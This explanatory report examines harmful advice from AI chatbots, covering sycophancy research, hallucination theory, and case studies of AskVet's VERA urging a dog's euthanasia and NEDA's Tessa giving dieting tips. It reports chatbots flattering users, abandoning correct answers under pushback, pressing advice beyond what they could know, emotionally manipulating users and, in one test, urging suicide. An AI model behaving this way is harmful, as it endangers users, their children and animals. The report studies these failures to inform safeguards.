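# Harmful advice from AI chatbots: reported cases, causes and safeguards

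## What counts as harmful advice, and how cases come to light

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have asked chatbots what to do about an illness, a diet, a sick pet or a wish to die, and some of the replies have been dangerous. Harmful advice means a reply that recommends, plans or encourages an action likely to injure the user or someone in the user's care, including a child or an animal. A wrong date in a school essay doesn't count, because nobody gets hurt by acting on it. A dangerous reply counts even if the user ignored it, because the injury only has to be likely.

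### How a chatbot forms a reply

A chatbot writes its replies using a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to predict what comes next. Given "Mary had a little", a language model supplies "lamb", as most people would, CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains. At the start of training, the predictions are close to random. For each passage in the training text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the real continuation more likely. To write a reply, the model predicts one word (or fragment of a word), adds it to the text and predicts again. Several continuations are usually plausible and the choice among them is partly random, so the same question can get different answers, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* notes.

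After this stage, the model, which researchers call a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers next train it on sample instructions paired with suitable responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then use preference training, which adjusts the model to produce replies that people, or a model of people's ratings, score highly. Usually, human raters compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses those choices to train a reward model, which scores new replies in the raters' place, and then trains the chatbot's model to write replies that score well.

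The finished model also works from text that the user may never see. The operator of a chatbot, such as a charity or a shop, gives it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that precede anything the user writes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company ranks conflicting instructions. OpenAI, the developers who build on its models and the users can all give instructions, and the higher authority should prevail. OpenAI concedes in the same post that its released models do not yet fully behave as the written rules intend.

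Before each reply, the model receives the system prompt and the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it praised a plan earlier, that praise is now part of the text it continues. Memory extends this effect across conversations. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with short notes, mostly ones the user had asked it to keep. A year later it started drawing on past chats, and in 2026 OpenAI introduced a stronger system that compiles a picture of the user in the background, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* warns that ChatGPT does not remember every detail from past chats. A chatbot may therefore remember that a user is vegetarian but not that they once mentioned an allergy.

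### Why fluent text can be wrong

None of these steps checks whether the advice is sound. An operator can add checks such as a web search or a classifier (a separate model that labels messages, for example as showing suicide risk), but the model will write fluently with or without them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mathematical account of why smoothness and truth come apart. They compare two tasks: writing a valid statement, and sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid and erroneous statements into the right piles. Writing turns out to be the harder one. In simplified form their result reads:

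error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting

The full version subtracts two corrections, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so it can tell good spelling from bad almost perfectly and rarely misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday often enough cannot tell it from the 364 wrong dates. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even though its sentences are grammatical. Safe doses for uncommon combinations of illnesses are probably also hard to learn from patterns, more like birthdays than spelling.

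Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from writing "I don't know", because they award a point for a correct answer and nothing for an admission of doubt. A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, and developers tune their models to do well on such tests. Raters may also discourage admissions of doubt. They often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit the preference, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Training has therefore made a model's confident tone a less reliable sign of accuracy, which can mislead readers who trust that tone as they reasonably might with a doctor.

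### Where the agreeableness comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The usual explanation is preference training. Raters like replies that accept their premises, the reward model learns the rule of thumb that agreement is good, and training against that reward strengthens the tendency to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this mechanism formally.

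Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that developers' choice of training examples may be more to blame for sycophancy than raters' tastes. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using the copies developers had released after every training stage. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the score they would show after preference training. The test closest to everyday advice uses open-ended personal questions and moral dilemmas, and measures whether the reply validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should challenge. On that test, the three base models scored between 41 and 53 per cent, rising to between 75 and 84 per cent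 after supervised fine-tuning.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two behaviours that earlier work had treated as one. Base models already defer to a claim placed in the question ("I think the answer is B"), and they give a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Base models mostly don't drop a stated answer because the user objects, but every copy with later training does. When the objection names an alternative, most of these later copies abandon firmly held answers about as readily as uncertain ones. This second behaviour is the worrying one for advice, because a model may have the right information and give it up when a user objects without offering an argument.

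The two studies partly disagree. Yang and colleagues found that base models often gave way to rebuttals, but their rebuttals escalated to justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues used only "I don't think that's right". This may explain much of the difference. Both teams tested small open models, and Yao and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on ChatGPT because OpenAI, like its main rivals, does not release the intermediate versions of its products. Even if preference training is not the main origin of sycophancy, it can still do damage in a particular product, and OpenAI has blamed short-term preference signals for one lapse in 2025.

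### Four failures that recur

The same harm can come from quite different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The examples are invented.

- **A factual error.** A chatbot tells a cat owner that lilies are harmless to cats, when they are poisonous.
- **Advice beyond what the system can know about the person.** A woman types that her chest feels tight, and the chatbot replies that it is only stress and she can stay at home.
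- **Agreement with a dangerous plan.** A man who has not slept for two days announces an overnight drive, and the chatbot praises his determination and maps the route.
- **Emotional manipulation**, which means moving a person towards a choice through guilt, flattery, affection or pressure instead of reasons. A companion character tells a user who is leaving for a therapy appointment that going would break its heart.

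Better information would fix the reply about lilies but not the one about the chest. Every general statement in that second reply might be true, but it passes judgement on a patient nobody has examined. OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation" or what safeguards exist outside the chat. A nurse on a telephone line has the same handicap, and works around it by asking questions and sending people to be examined. In the case of the driver, the model may well have learned plenty of correct information about fatigue and accidents, but it failed to resist a user who had already decided.

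The cause of manipulation is more disputed. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), by the psychiatrist Frances and the student Ramos, asserts that developers' highest priority has been to keep people engaged. The footnote for that claim cites a marketing guide, which is thin support for a statement about the whole industry. OpenAI says it aims to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. A simpler explanation may be enough for companion chatbots, which are sold as friends, partners or characters. If the system prompt casts the model as a devoted lover, it is likely to plead when the user says goodbye, whether or not anyone at the company wanted it to.

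Real cases often combine these faults. A chatbot may misstate a risk, agree with a plan the user bases on that error, and then discourage the user from telling anyone.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A chatbot caused an injury only if it said certain things, the person acted on them, and the person would otherwise have done something different. Most public evidence concerns only what the chatbot said.

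| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Second-hand story | Someone believes a chatbot played a part | Whether the exchange took place as told |
| Screenshot | The wording of a reply, if the image is genuine | What the user typed earlier, and what happened next |
| Full chat log | The order of messages, and who first raised the plan | The rest of the person's life |
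| Clinical case report | Diagnosis, timing, test results, other medical explanations | Whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway |
| Complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) | What one side alleges, often with extracts from the chats | Whether the allegations are true, and what the extracts omit |
| Company's admission | A fault in the system, from the party that holds the records | Whether the fault affected a given person |
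| Court finding | Facts and responsibility, to a legal standard of proof | How often the same thing happens to others |
| Controlled test | How often a system fails on chosen messages | Whether a real user would have come to harm |

A full log is the best of these for reconstructing a conversation, but it normally lacks the system prompt, the model version, the memory the model received at the time and any classifier labels, all of which the company holds. An investigator cannot recover them by asking the same question again, because the reply varies between attempts and the company may have since replaced the model. For the same reasons, a failure to reproduce a screenshot is weak evidence that somebody faked it.

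Lawsuits have made many of the most detailed conversations public, but readers easily misjudge how much those lawsuits have proved. The complaint and the company's answer each present one side's case. A judge's refusal to dismiss a case usually means that the allegations would support a claim if true, and a settlement ends the dispute without a court deciding who was right.

Tests have the opposite weakness, because they are well controlled but their users are artificial. Frances and Ramos describe one in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy to ten popular chatbots, several of which urged suicide. This shows that commercial systems could produce such replies at the time, and no grieving family or lawyer selected the extracts. But one man's session with each bot can't give a reliable estimate of how often such replies occur. For that, a tester has to send fixed messages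 many times and grade the replies by rules set beforehand. Even such a test measures only what the system writes. Measuring the effect on people would require giving dangerous advice to some of them at random, which no ethics board would allow.

### The missing denominator

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, as the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). If one in a million of them received a dangerous reply in a given week, that would be 1,200 people, while one in a hundred million would be 12. We cannot tell from the published cases which rate is closer to the truth, because nobody collects cases systematically. A case typically surfaces when a relative finds the conversation on a dead person's phone, a lawyer takes on a client, or a journalist follows up a message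 from a reader. Other cases may go unreported because the person recovered and never connected the harm to the advice, or because they lived alone and nobody looked through their conversations after they died.

Frances and Ramos collected cases from academic databases, news media and technology journalism between November 2024 and July 2025, and they call the collection "necessarily anecdotal". It includes a woman with severe mental illness whom ChatGPT reportedly persuaded that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. That story is second-hand, and repetition in later articles does not corroborate it. The collection shows what can go wrong, but not how often. It also can't be used to rank companies' products, because the chatbot with the most users will tend to produce the most cases even if it is no more dangerous per conversation.

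Trends over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, so its audience grew by a third in about seven months. Reported cases could have risen by a third over the same period without any change in the system, and press attention could have raised them further. Total users are also a crude denominator. For medication errors, the denominator should be the number of conversations in which somebody asks about changing a dose. For suicide, one would also need to know how many users would have died without a chatbot, since some people in a population of 1.2 billion die by suicide every day. Only the companies hold the conversations needed to calculate such rates.

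## A pet-health chatbot recommends putting a dog down: AskVet's VERA

AskVet, an American pet-health company, launched a chatbot named VERA in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. AskVet (2023) announced that VERA combined ChatGPT with more than 1.5 million recorded conversations between veterinarians and pet owners, and would answer questions "without having to wait for an appointment or consultation". The company also offered VERA to pet brands, claiming that they could cut customer-support and training costs by 70 to 80 per cent if the chatbot handled common questions and staff handled only the most complex ones.

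AskVet previously relied on people for this work. In *Telehealth increases accessibility and visibility of veterinary care*, an interview from the American Animal Hospital Association, the veterinary surgeon Cherice Roth recalls joining the company as "Dr. Number 15".

### The exchange as Laura Preston reports it

A few months after the launch, AskVet's chief executive, Cal Lai, told a story about VERA at Project Voice, a conference on conversational AI in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The writer Laura Preston heard it there and retold it in her essay "An Age of Hyperabundance" in the literary magazine n+1 (issue 47, 2024).

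A woman wrote to VERA that her elderly dog had diarrhoea. "Your dog is at the end of his life," the chatbot answered. "I recommend euthanasia." The woman was distressed and, as Lai told it, in denial about the dog's condition. VERA, which had her location, sent her a list of nearby clinics that could put the dog down. She did not reply at first. When she said she could not pay, VERA sent a list of shelters. She eventually had the dog put down and later wrote to thank the chatbot.

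Lai presented this as a success because "the woman forgot she was talking to a bot", a line Futurism quotes from the essay. Preston saw "a series of escalating tactics" that had persuaded an unwilling owner to end her dog's life. Screenshots of the passage later spread on social media, where most readers sided with Preston, some of them furiously.

### When it happened and how good the evidence is

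The conference took place in April 2023. Futurism's article places it "back in April", which could be read as April 2024 because the essay came out that year. Preston mentions as news the American football player Aaron Rodgers's trade to the New York Jets, which WTMJ's *Green Bay Packers agree to trade franchise quarterback Aaron Rodgers to Jets* (2023) reported on 24 April. His old club, the Green Bay Packers, confirmed it that Wednesday in *Packers trade QB Aaron Rodgers to New York Jets*. Residential Tech Today's event calendar entry, *Project Voice 2022*, has the wrong year in its heading but lists the conference for 24 to 28 April 2023. Preston also writes that the conference was in its eighth year, which matches 2023 because it has run annually since 2016, according to Call Centre Helper's *Project Voice Annual Conference*.

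The organiser's write-up, This Week in Voice's *Welcome To The Future* (2023), indicates that the smaller industry sessions took up half of the Tuesday. If Lai spoke in one of those, he told the story on 25 April, eleven weeks after VERA's launch. GPT-4 reached paying ChatGPT users only on 14 March 2023, according to the timeline in SAVA's *VN October 2024* (2024), a newsletter for South African vets. VERA was therefore probably running on GPT-3.5 or, at the latest, the first GPT-4 when it wrote the replies, so the story is poor evidence about any pet chatbot on sale now, including VERA.

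All public information about the exchange comes from Preston's account of one talk by Lai. She quotes Lai quoting VERA, and he may have been paraphrasing from memory. Both also had a point to make. Lai was promoting a product. Preston, who is writing a book on AI according to CJR's *Laura Preston*, attended as the conference's "honorary contrarian speaker", a role Longreads says she received because she doubted the technology's promise. The story is hardly more credible for coming from the chief executive whose product it describes, because people rarely invent stories against their own interest but Lai does not seem to have found this one alarming.

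The conference's organiser, Project Voice, says about 600 people attended, so others probably heard the talk, but none of them appears to have confirmed or disputed Preston's version in print. Neither a transcript of the chat nor the owner's name seems to be public. Futurism asked AskVet for comment, but its article contains no reply from the company.

Some evidence suggests, however, that VERA usually referred people to a vet. When it launched, the editors of a trade newsletter asked it three questions, and every answer ended by sending them to a veterinarian or to poison control, according to Augustine (2023), in *AskVet Launches VERA, the world's first "Answer Engine for Animal Health"*. Three questions are very few, and the newsletter labelled the item as complimentary commercial content. Lai may have left a referral out of his story because it would have spoiled the point, or VERA may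 have failed to give one in a longer and more emotional conversation, but we would need the log to know.

### What went wrong, if the story is accurate

Diarrhoea is one of the most common complaints in dogs. In an old dog, the cause may be something he ate from a bin, a change of food, a parasite, a new medicine, pancreatitis, kidney disease or a bowel tumour. Some of these can be fatal, but many clear up within days. A vet on the telephone would ask how long the diarrhoea had lasted, whether there was blood or vomiting, whether the dog was eating and drinking, and whether he had lost weight. The story includes no such questions. "Without an exam and history, you cannot narrow things down," says the veterinarian in Vetster's *Can ChatGPT be trusted for pet health advice?*. Vetster sells online vet appointments, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but few vets would dispute it.

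VERA's advice went beyond what the system could establish, like a chatbot's assurance that a tight chest is only stress. Sycophancy was not the cause, because VERA did not flatter the owner or adopt her view, and it kept to its recommendation when she resisted. Training the system to hold its position against users more firmly would have made this conversation worse.

AskVet does not appear to have published VERA's instructions or training details, so any explanation of why the chatbot persisted is a guess. One possibility is that the model was continuing from its own first recommendation. Once a conversation contains a recommendation of euthanasia, a list of clinics is a likely continuation, and so is a list of cheaper ones when the user mentions money. Another possible explanation is AskVet's archive of 1.5 million conversations, which must include many in which a vet gently told an owner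 that an old animal was near death. Those vets had usually asked questions first, seen a photograph or known what another vet had found. A model can learn the tone and conclusion of such messages without learning to gather the information that justified them.

The owner's objections could have changed the advice. An owner who doesn't believe her dog is dying may have seen him eat breakfast and wag his tail, and a vet would want to know that. Lack of money is a harder problem, and vets struggle with it too. University of Copenhagen's *Ethicists' commentary on the veterinary-client-patient relationship* (2024) discusses a cat whose breathing worsened after a first visit and whose owner could not pay for a second. But an owner who cannot afford euthanasia might still afford a basic examination or qualify for a charity clinic, and VERA apparently mentioned neither.

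VERA did refer the woman to veterinarians, since the clinics on its list employ them. A vet at one of those clinics could have examined the dog, found something treatable and declined to euthanize it, or may have confirmed that the dog was dying. Neither Lai nor Preston seems to have described the appointment. But VERA sent her for euthanasia rather than an examination, so she would have arrived believing that somebody had already settled the medical question.

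### Was the dog dying anyway?

Lai's version could be right. The woman may have described far more than one symptom, such as months of weight loss or a cancer that her own vet had found, and Lai could well have left those details out of a short talk about how human the chatbot seemed. His remark that she was in denial makes most sense if her messages made the dog's decline plain. Owners in that position need practical help. Vets treat planned euthanasia as an ordinary part of their work, and AAHA's *End-of-Life Care* quotes a journalist who grieved more for his dog than he had for his grandparents. An owner grieving that much may be grateful for an address and a telephone number. Many shelters put animals down for less than a private clinic charges, so the second list may have been a kindness. Delaying the decision can also prolong the animal's pain.

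Her message of thanks is only weak support for this reading. An owner who has put her dog down on the advice that he was dying has strong reason to keep believing it. She would thank the chatbot whether the advice was right or wrong, and she would never find out which unless somebody examined the body. For the same reason, a company that judges its pet chatbot by owner satisfaction would score this conversation as good in either case.

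VERA should have advised the owner to have a vet see the dog that day. If he was dying, this would have cost her little extra, because she needed a vet for the euthanasia anyway and the vet could have examined him in the same visit. If he had a parasite, it would have saved his life. VERA's advice was wrong in either case, but we can't say that the dog came to harm without knowing which condition he had.

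### What a veterinarian does before recommending euthanasia

A vet normally begins by taking the dog's history, checking its weight, temperature, gums and heart, and feeling its belly for pain or lumps. If the dog has diarrhoea, the vet may then test its stool and blood. The vet is trying to find out what is wrong and whether treatment could help, since that determines how the dog will feel next week.

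Many vets then use a quality-of-life scale to talk the decision through with the owner. A common one, by the American veterinary oncologist Alice Villalobos, scores seven items from 0 (very bad) to 10 (ideal), and a total above 35 out of 70 counts as an acceptable quality of life. Bruno, an invented example, is a 13-year-old labrador who has had diarrhoea for two days. His vet finds whipworm, a gut parasite, and treats it.

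| Item | With diarrhoea | Ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt (pain and breathing) | 7 | 8 |
| Hunger | 3 | 8 |
| Hydration | 4 | 9 |
| Hygiene | 2 | 8 |
| Happiness | 5 | 7 |
| Mobility | 6 | 6 |
| More good days than bad | 5 | 7 |
| **Total** | **32** | **53** |

Bruno scores 32 on the first day, below the cut-off of 35, and an owner who filled in the form at home that evening might conclude that he should be put down. A dog with an inoperable tumour could get the same score. The two dogs differ in their diagnosis, which is why vets use the scale alongside an examination and repeat it over several days. The cut-off is a clinician's rule of thumb and shouldn't decide anything by itself. Even so, the scale shows how little information VERA had. Diarrhoea mainly affects the hygiene and hydration scores, and old age, the other fact in the story, isn't on the scale.

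In the United States, the law also requires a veterinarian-client-patient relationship. This generally means that a vet has taken responsibility for a particular animal and knows its condition well enough to make judgements about it, usually from a recent examination. State laws set the details, and some states let a vet establish the relationship by video. Without it, a vet on the telehealth service Airvet may not diagnose, treat or prescribe, according to Airvet's *Pet Parent Terms Of Service*. The American Kennel Club's pet helpline works without such a relationship, and under AKC's *Terms of Use* the trained people who answer its calls cannot diagnose diseases or recommend medicines. By this standard, a human adviser with the information VERA had should not have told the woman that her dog was dying.

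Professional guidance is still changing. According to headlines from the American Veterinary Medical Association, its board had updated its telemedicine policy by December 2025, and the board's chair had reported on the association's work on AI. Meanwhile, AskVet has made bolder claims about VERA. The V stood for "Virtual" at launch, but it stands for "Veterinary" in a later AskVet entry on a page by the events company Kisaco Research. The entry calls VERA "the world's only AI veterinarian" and offers it for medical triage.

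### Tests of chatbots on sick pets

Triage means deciding how soon an animal needs to be seen, and by whom. It does not require a diagnosis, so it is a more reasonable job for a chatbot than VERA's. In April 2025 the British company Vet-AI compared its own triage tool with Google's Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.0. Vets read 48 simulated conversations with pet owners without knowing which system had produced each one. Improve International's *Vet-AI's automated triage tool outperforms leading AI models in clinical testing* reports that they rated Vet-AI's tool accurate in 81 per cent of cases, Gemini in 69 per cent and ChatGPT in 50 per cent. The vets also judged that Vet-AI's tool had stopped asking questions at the right moment in 81 per cent of cases, and Gemini in 75 per cent.

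These percentages all match whole numbers out of sixteen (13, 12, 11 and 8), which suggests that each system produced sixteen of the 48 conversations. If so, Vet-AI's lead over Gemini in accuracy comes down to two conversations. Its lead over ChatGPT, 13 against 8, is also weak evidence, because two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. Vet-AI ran the test on its own product, and several newer versions of both rivals have come out since. The result I would keep is that Vet-AI's tool fell short in about one conversation in five, even in a test the company designed.

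Vetster's veterinarian ran a simpler test, asking ChatGPT common pet-health questions and checking the replies, some of which contained invented facts. Neither test covers what reportedly happened with VERA. To test for that, a tester would need scripted conversations in which the owner of an old dog with a treatable illness objects, hesitates and says they have little money over several messages. The tester would count how often the chatbot gives a prognosis before asking any questions, and how often it recommends euthanasia again after the owner objects.

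### Safeguards that would have fitted

Better sources are probably not the remedy here, because VERA already had a large veterinary archive, and an archive can't supply the results of an examination that nobody has carried out. Cornell University's veterinary college opened a dog-health chatbot in 2025 that draws on the college's diagnostic database, its guide to laboratory results and more than ten gigabytes of teaching material, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Big Red Bark Chat Uses AI to Answer Dog Owners' Questions* (2025). Those sources should reduce factual errors, but they can't replace an examination either.

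Limiting VERA's scope would address the fault more directly. AskVet could have barred it from stating that an animal is dying or recommending euthanasia, much as the Kennel Club's helpline bars its staff from diagnosing. VERA might not always follow an instruction in its system prompt, so a classifier should also check each reply before the owner sees it. The limit should still let VERA answer practical questions about euthanasia. An owner whose vet has already found terminal cancer may want to know what the procedure costs and whether she can stay in the room. Refusing to answer her would be over-refusal, which means declining or deflecting a request the chatbot could have answered safely and usefully.

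The next safeguard is a mandatory referral for an examination, stating how urgent it is. A version was on the market within a year of VERA's launch. JustAnswer (2023) announced a ChatGPT add-on that follows every answer about a pet with an offer of a free review by a vet or an animal-behaviour expert. The owner can decline, which is acceptable for a question about kibble but not for one about ending a dog's life. In that case, the chatbot should hand over the conversation without being asked. Owners seem to value having both a chatbot's answer and an expert's. AARP's *Your Veterinarian May Be Using AI to Treat Your Pet* describes a couple facing an $8,500 emergency operation on their pet. The husband asked ChatGPT, the wife asked a human expert online, and they agreed to the surgery after comparing the answers. They were checking the judgement of a hospital that had seen the animal, which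 is much safer than using a chatbot to replace that judgement.

AI tools can still pose risks when a vet is involved. Dogster's *The Algorithm in the Exam Room* covers a lawsuit alleging that an AI tool from the animal-health company Zoetis misread a slide at a veterinary clinic. No court has ruled on the claim, and Zoetis had not publicly responded in detail when the article appeared.

Finally, AskVet could have followed up on what happened to the animals. An unverified customer review on the App Store's *AskVet* page says that human staff at its earlier service got in touch the day after a consultation and sent a gift in the pet's memory. Staff who contact owners could also ask what the vet found and, with the owner's permission, call the clinic. If AskVet had done this for every conversation in which VERA mentioned euthanasia, it would have known how many of those dogs had a treatable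 condition.

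## An eating-disorder charity's chatbot gives dieting tips: Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put a chatbot called Tessa on its website in February 2022. It took Tessa down on 30 May 2023 because the bot had given visitors weight-loss tips. Unlike VERA, Tessa was developed by clinical researchers, used a fixed set of answers and had been tested in a randomised trial. But the company that ran Tessa had since changed how the bot produced some of its answers, and NEDA says nobody asked its permission.

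### What the researchers built

Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and other universities designed Tessa to deliver Body Positive, a course of eight text conversations about body image, media, eating and exercise. They meant it for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one. An earlier online version of the course worked better when a human moderator encouraged the users, but moderators cost too much for a large audience. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) explains that the chatbot was supposed to provide some of that encouragement automatically.

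Tessa was a rule-based chatbot. The researchers wrote its replies in advance, and software picked one by spotting keywords or judging whether the user's message was positive, negative or unsure. A generative chatbot such as ChatGPT composes a new reply each time. A clinician can check all of a rule-based chatbot's replies in advance, but can't foresee every message they will be used to answer. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to take a pat on the back. Another user wrote that she felt best about her body when she was underweight, and Tessa called her answer "awesome".

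Chan and colleagues found these exchanges by reading transcripts from 2,409 users. They replaced most of the praise with neutral wording, and from March 2020 they found only minor errors. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, since an AI algorithm helped to choose the replies, and Chan and colleagues also call it a hybrid. Still, software that only chooses replies from a list can't make up a diet plan, though it can pick a badly unsuitable reply.

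The team reported its randomised trial in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), having assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell about a fifth of a standard deviation further in the chatbot group, which psychologists usually call a small effect. Overall symptoms of disordered eating improved more in that group at three months but not at six, and the chatbot made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety or belief in a thin ideal.

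At six months, the odds of being free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high in the chatbot group as on the waiting list (odds ratio 2.13, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). As a hypothetical example, if 90 of every 100 women on the waiting list stayed well, that ratio would mean about 95 of every 100 did in the chatbot group, with an interval of 92 to 97. The women on the waiting list had no substitute programme, so the trial can't separate the effect of Tessa's content from the effect of any friendly attention.

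### The helpline closes and the screenshots appear

NEDA also ran a helpline, which nearly 70,000 people used in 2022. On 27 March 2023 its staff formally told the charity they had voted to unionise. Four days later they learned that they would lose their jobs, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. NEDA denies that the job losses were related to the union. Its managers said that contacts had doubled since before the pandemic, that many came from people who were suicidal or in medical danger, and that volunteers lacked crisis training. They also cited rising insurance costs and delays of 6 to 11 days in answering messages.

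NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later denied that the charity had replaced the helpline with a bot. But on a recording of the call with staff, the board's chair announces "a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1".

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, decided to try Tessa when she heard about the closure. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its answer included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it recommended losing one to two pounds a week, keeping to a daily calorie limit and weighing herself regularly. The exchange lasted 35 minutes, and The Wall Street Journal says it reviewed her screenshots (*A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders*, 2023).

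Fortune (2023) reported Maxwell's claim that NEDA officials posted on social media that her account was a lie, then deleted the post after she sent them the screenshots. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* recounts that Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, then asked Tessa questions her patients had asked and got similar advice. NEDA suspended the bot less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

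The evidence for Tessa's advice is much better than the evidence for VERA's. Maxwell and Conason independently got similar replies from Tessa, and neither the charity nor the vendor now disputes them. However, both were testing the bot, and no ordinary user seems to have said publicly that its advice made them ill.

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over that holiday weekend, or one in a thousand. The share of conversations containing bad advice could be higher, because most messages in a chat are greetings, short answers and course material. If conversations averaged 25 messages, there were 1,000 of them, and up to 25 (2.5 per cent) contained bad advice. But many visitors that weekend came to test Tessa with questions about weight, so the usual rate was probably lower.

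### Who knew that Tessa had changed

NEDA first blamed "bad actors", according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, and told Cheddar that somebody had "hacked" the chatbot. These explanations did not last, and neither fits an exchange that began with an ordinary visitor's question.

In June, Cass's founder and chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that Cass had added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022. He described it as an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023).

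The feature addressed a real weakness in the original Tessa, which met unexpected questions with lines such as "I don't have an answer to that yet". These replies annoyed people, and one user told it to get back in touch when it had a brain. A bot that could answer anything must have looked like an improvement, but the original had no script for coaching people who asked how to lose weight, and a bot for this audience should not do that.

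| Party | Its account of the upgrade | What complicates that account |
|---|---|---|
| NEDA (Thompson) | Nobody told the charity, which would have refused | Cass says NEDA itself reported a bad generated answer earlier in 2023 |
| Cass (Rauws) | The contract covered the change | Thompson quotes him, at first, as still trying to learn how "a closed system" had produced the advice |
| Researchers (Fitzsimmons-Craft) | They built a closed system and did not write the advice | They no longer took part in Tessa's development |

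I believe the researchers didn't know about the upgrade. Shortly before the scandal, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, told NPR that Tessa "can't go off the rails", and she probably wouldn't have said so if she had known. The accounts of NEDA and Cass could both be true, because a contract can permit upgrades that the client doesn't notice. The earlier report that Rauws mentions doesn't settle whether NEDA knew. Thompson says she does not know which incident he means, and a charity can complain about an answer without knowing that software composed it. Neither side appears to have published the contract.

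In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws says this text was scripted, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it. Both may be right, because Tessa ran on a wider platform with its own ready-made modules, some of which Chan and colleagues had switched off during their study. Ostroff's complaint contradicts NEDA's claim that 5,200 people had used Tessa without a complaint before that weekend in May.

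### Why ordinary diet advice is dangerous here

Doctors consider a loss of one to two pounds a week generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. But someone with anorexia may already be dangerously underweight, and losing more can damage the heart. In people with bulimia, strict dieting often triggers binges. Calorie limits and weigh-ins also add new rules to illnesses that already involve obsessive rules about food. *Private Yet Social* (2024) likewise notes that tracking food or exercise is harmless or useful for most people but can reinforce an eating disorder. Maxwell recognised Tessa's tips from the diet programme she was put on at age ten.

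The advice was therefore risky because of who might read it, not because it was factually wrong. A general health website could print the same sentence for readers trying to lower their blood pressure and do no harm. On NEDA's website, a reader with anorexia could take it as permission from the experts to keep losing weight. In the VERA case, only an examination could have shown whether the dog was dying, but Cass knew in advance what sort of person would use Tessa.

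Rauws says Cass restricted the AI component to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. Neither precaution addresses this fault. Authoritative sources on weight loss give much the same advice that Tessa gave. The disclaimer recommended consulting a healthcare provider, but according to Chan and colleagues, fewer than a fifth of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment.

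NEDA meant Tessa for people at risk of an eating disorder, not those who already had one, but no screening questionnaire reliably separates the two groups. The questionnaire in the researchers' study detects about 90 per cent of people with anorexia but only 55 per cent of those with purging disorder, who vomit or misuse laxatives without bingeing. A chatbot for people at risk will therefore reach some who are already ill, and its designers have to write for them too.

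### A changed system needs a new test

After the suspension, Thompson pointed out that Tessa had gone through a trial with 700 women, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary, instead cites a chatbot suspended in 2023, evidently Tessa, as proof that flaws can occur despite validation in randomised trials. Both treat two systems as one. The trial tested scripted conversations, and it remains reasonable evidence for those scripts. It provides no evidence about the answers that a generative model added later, because no woman in the trial received one.

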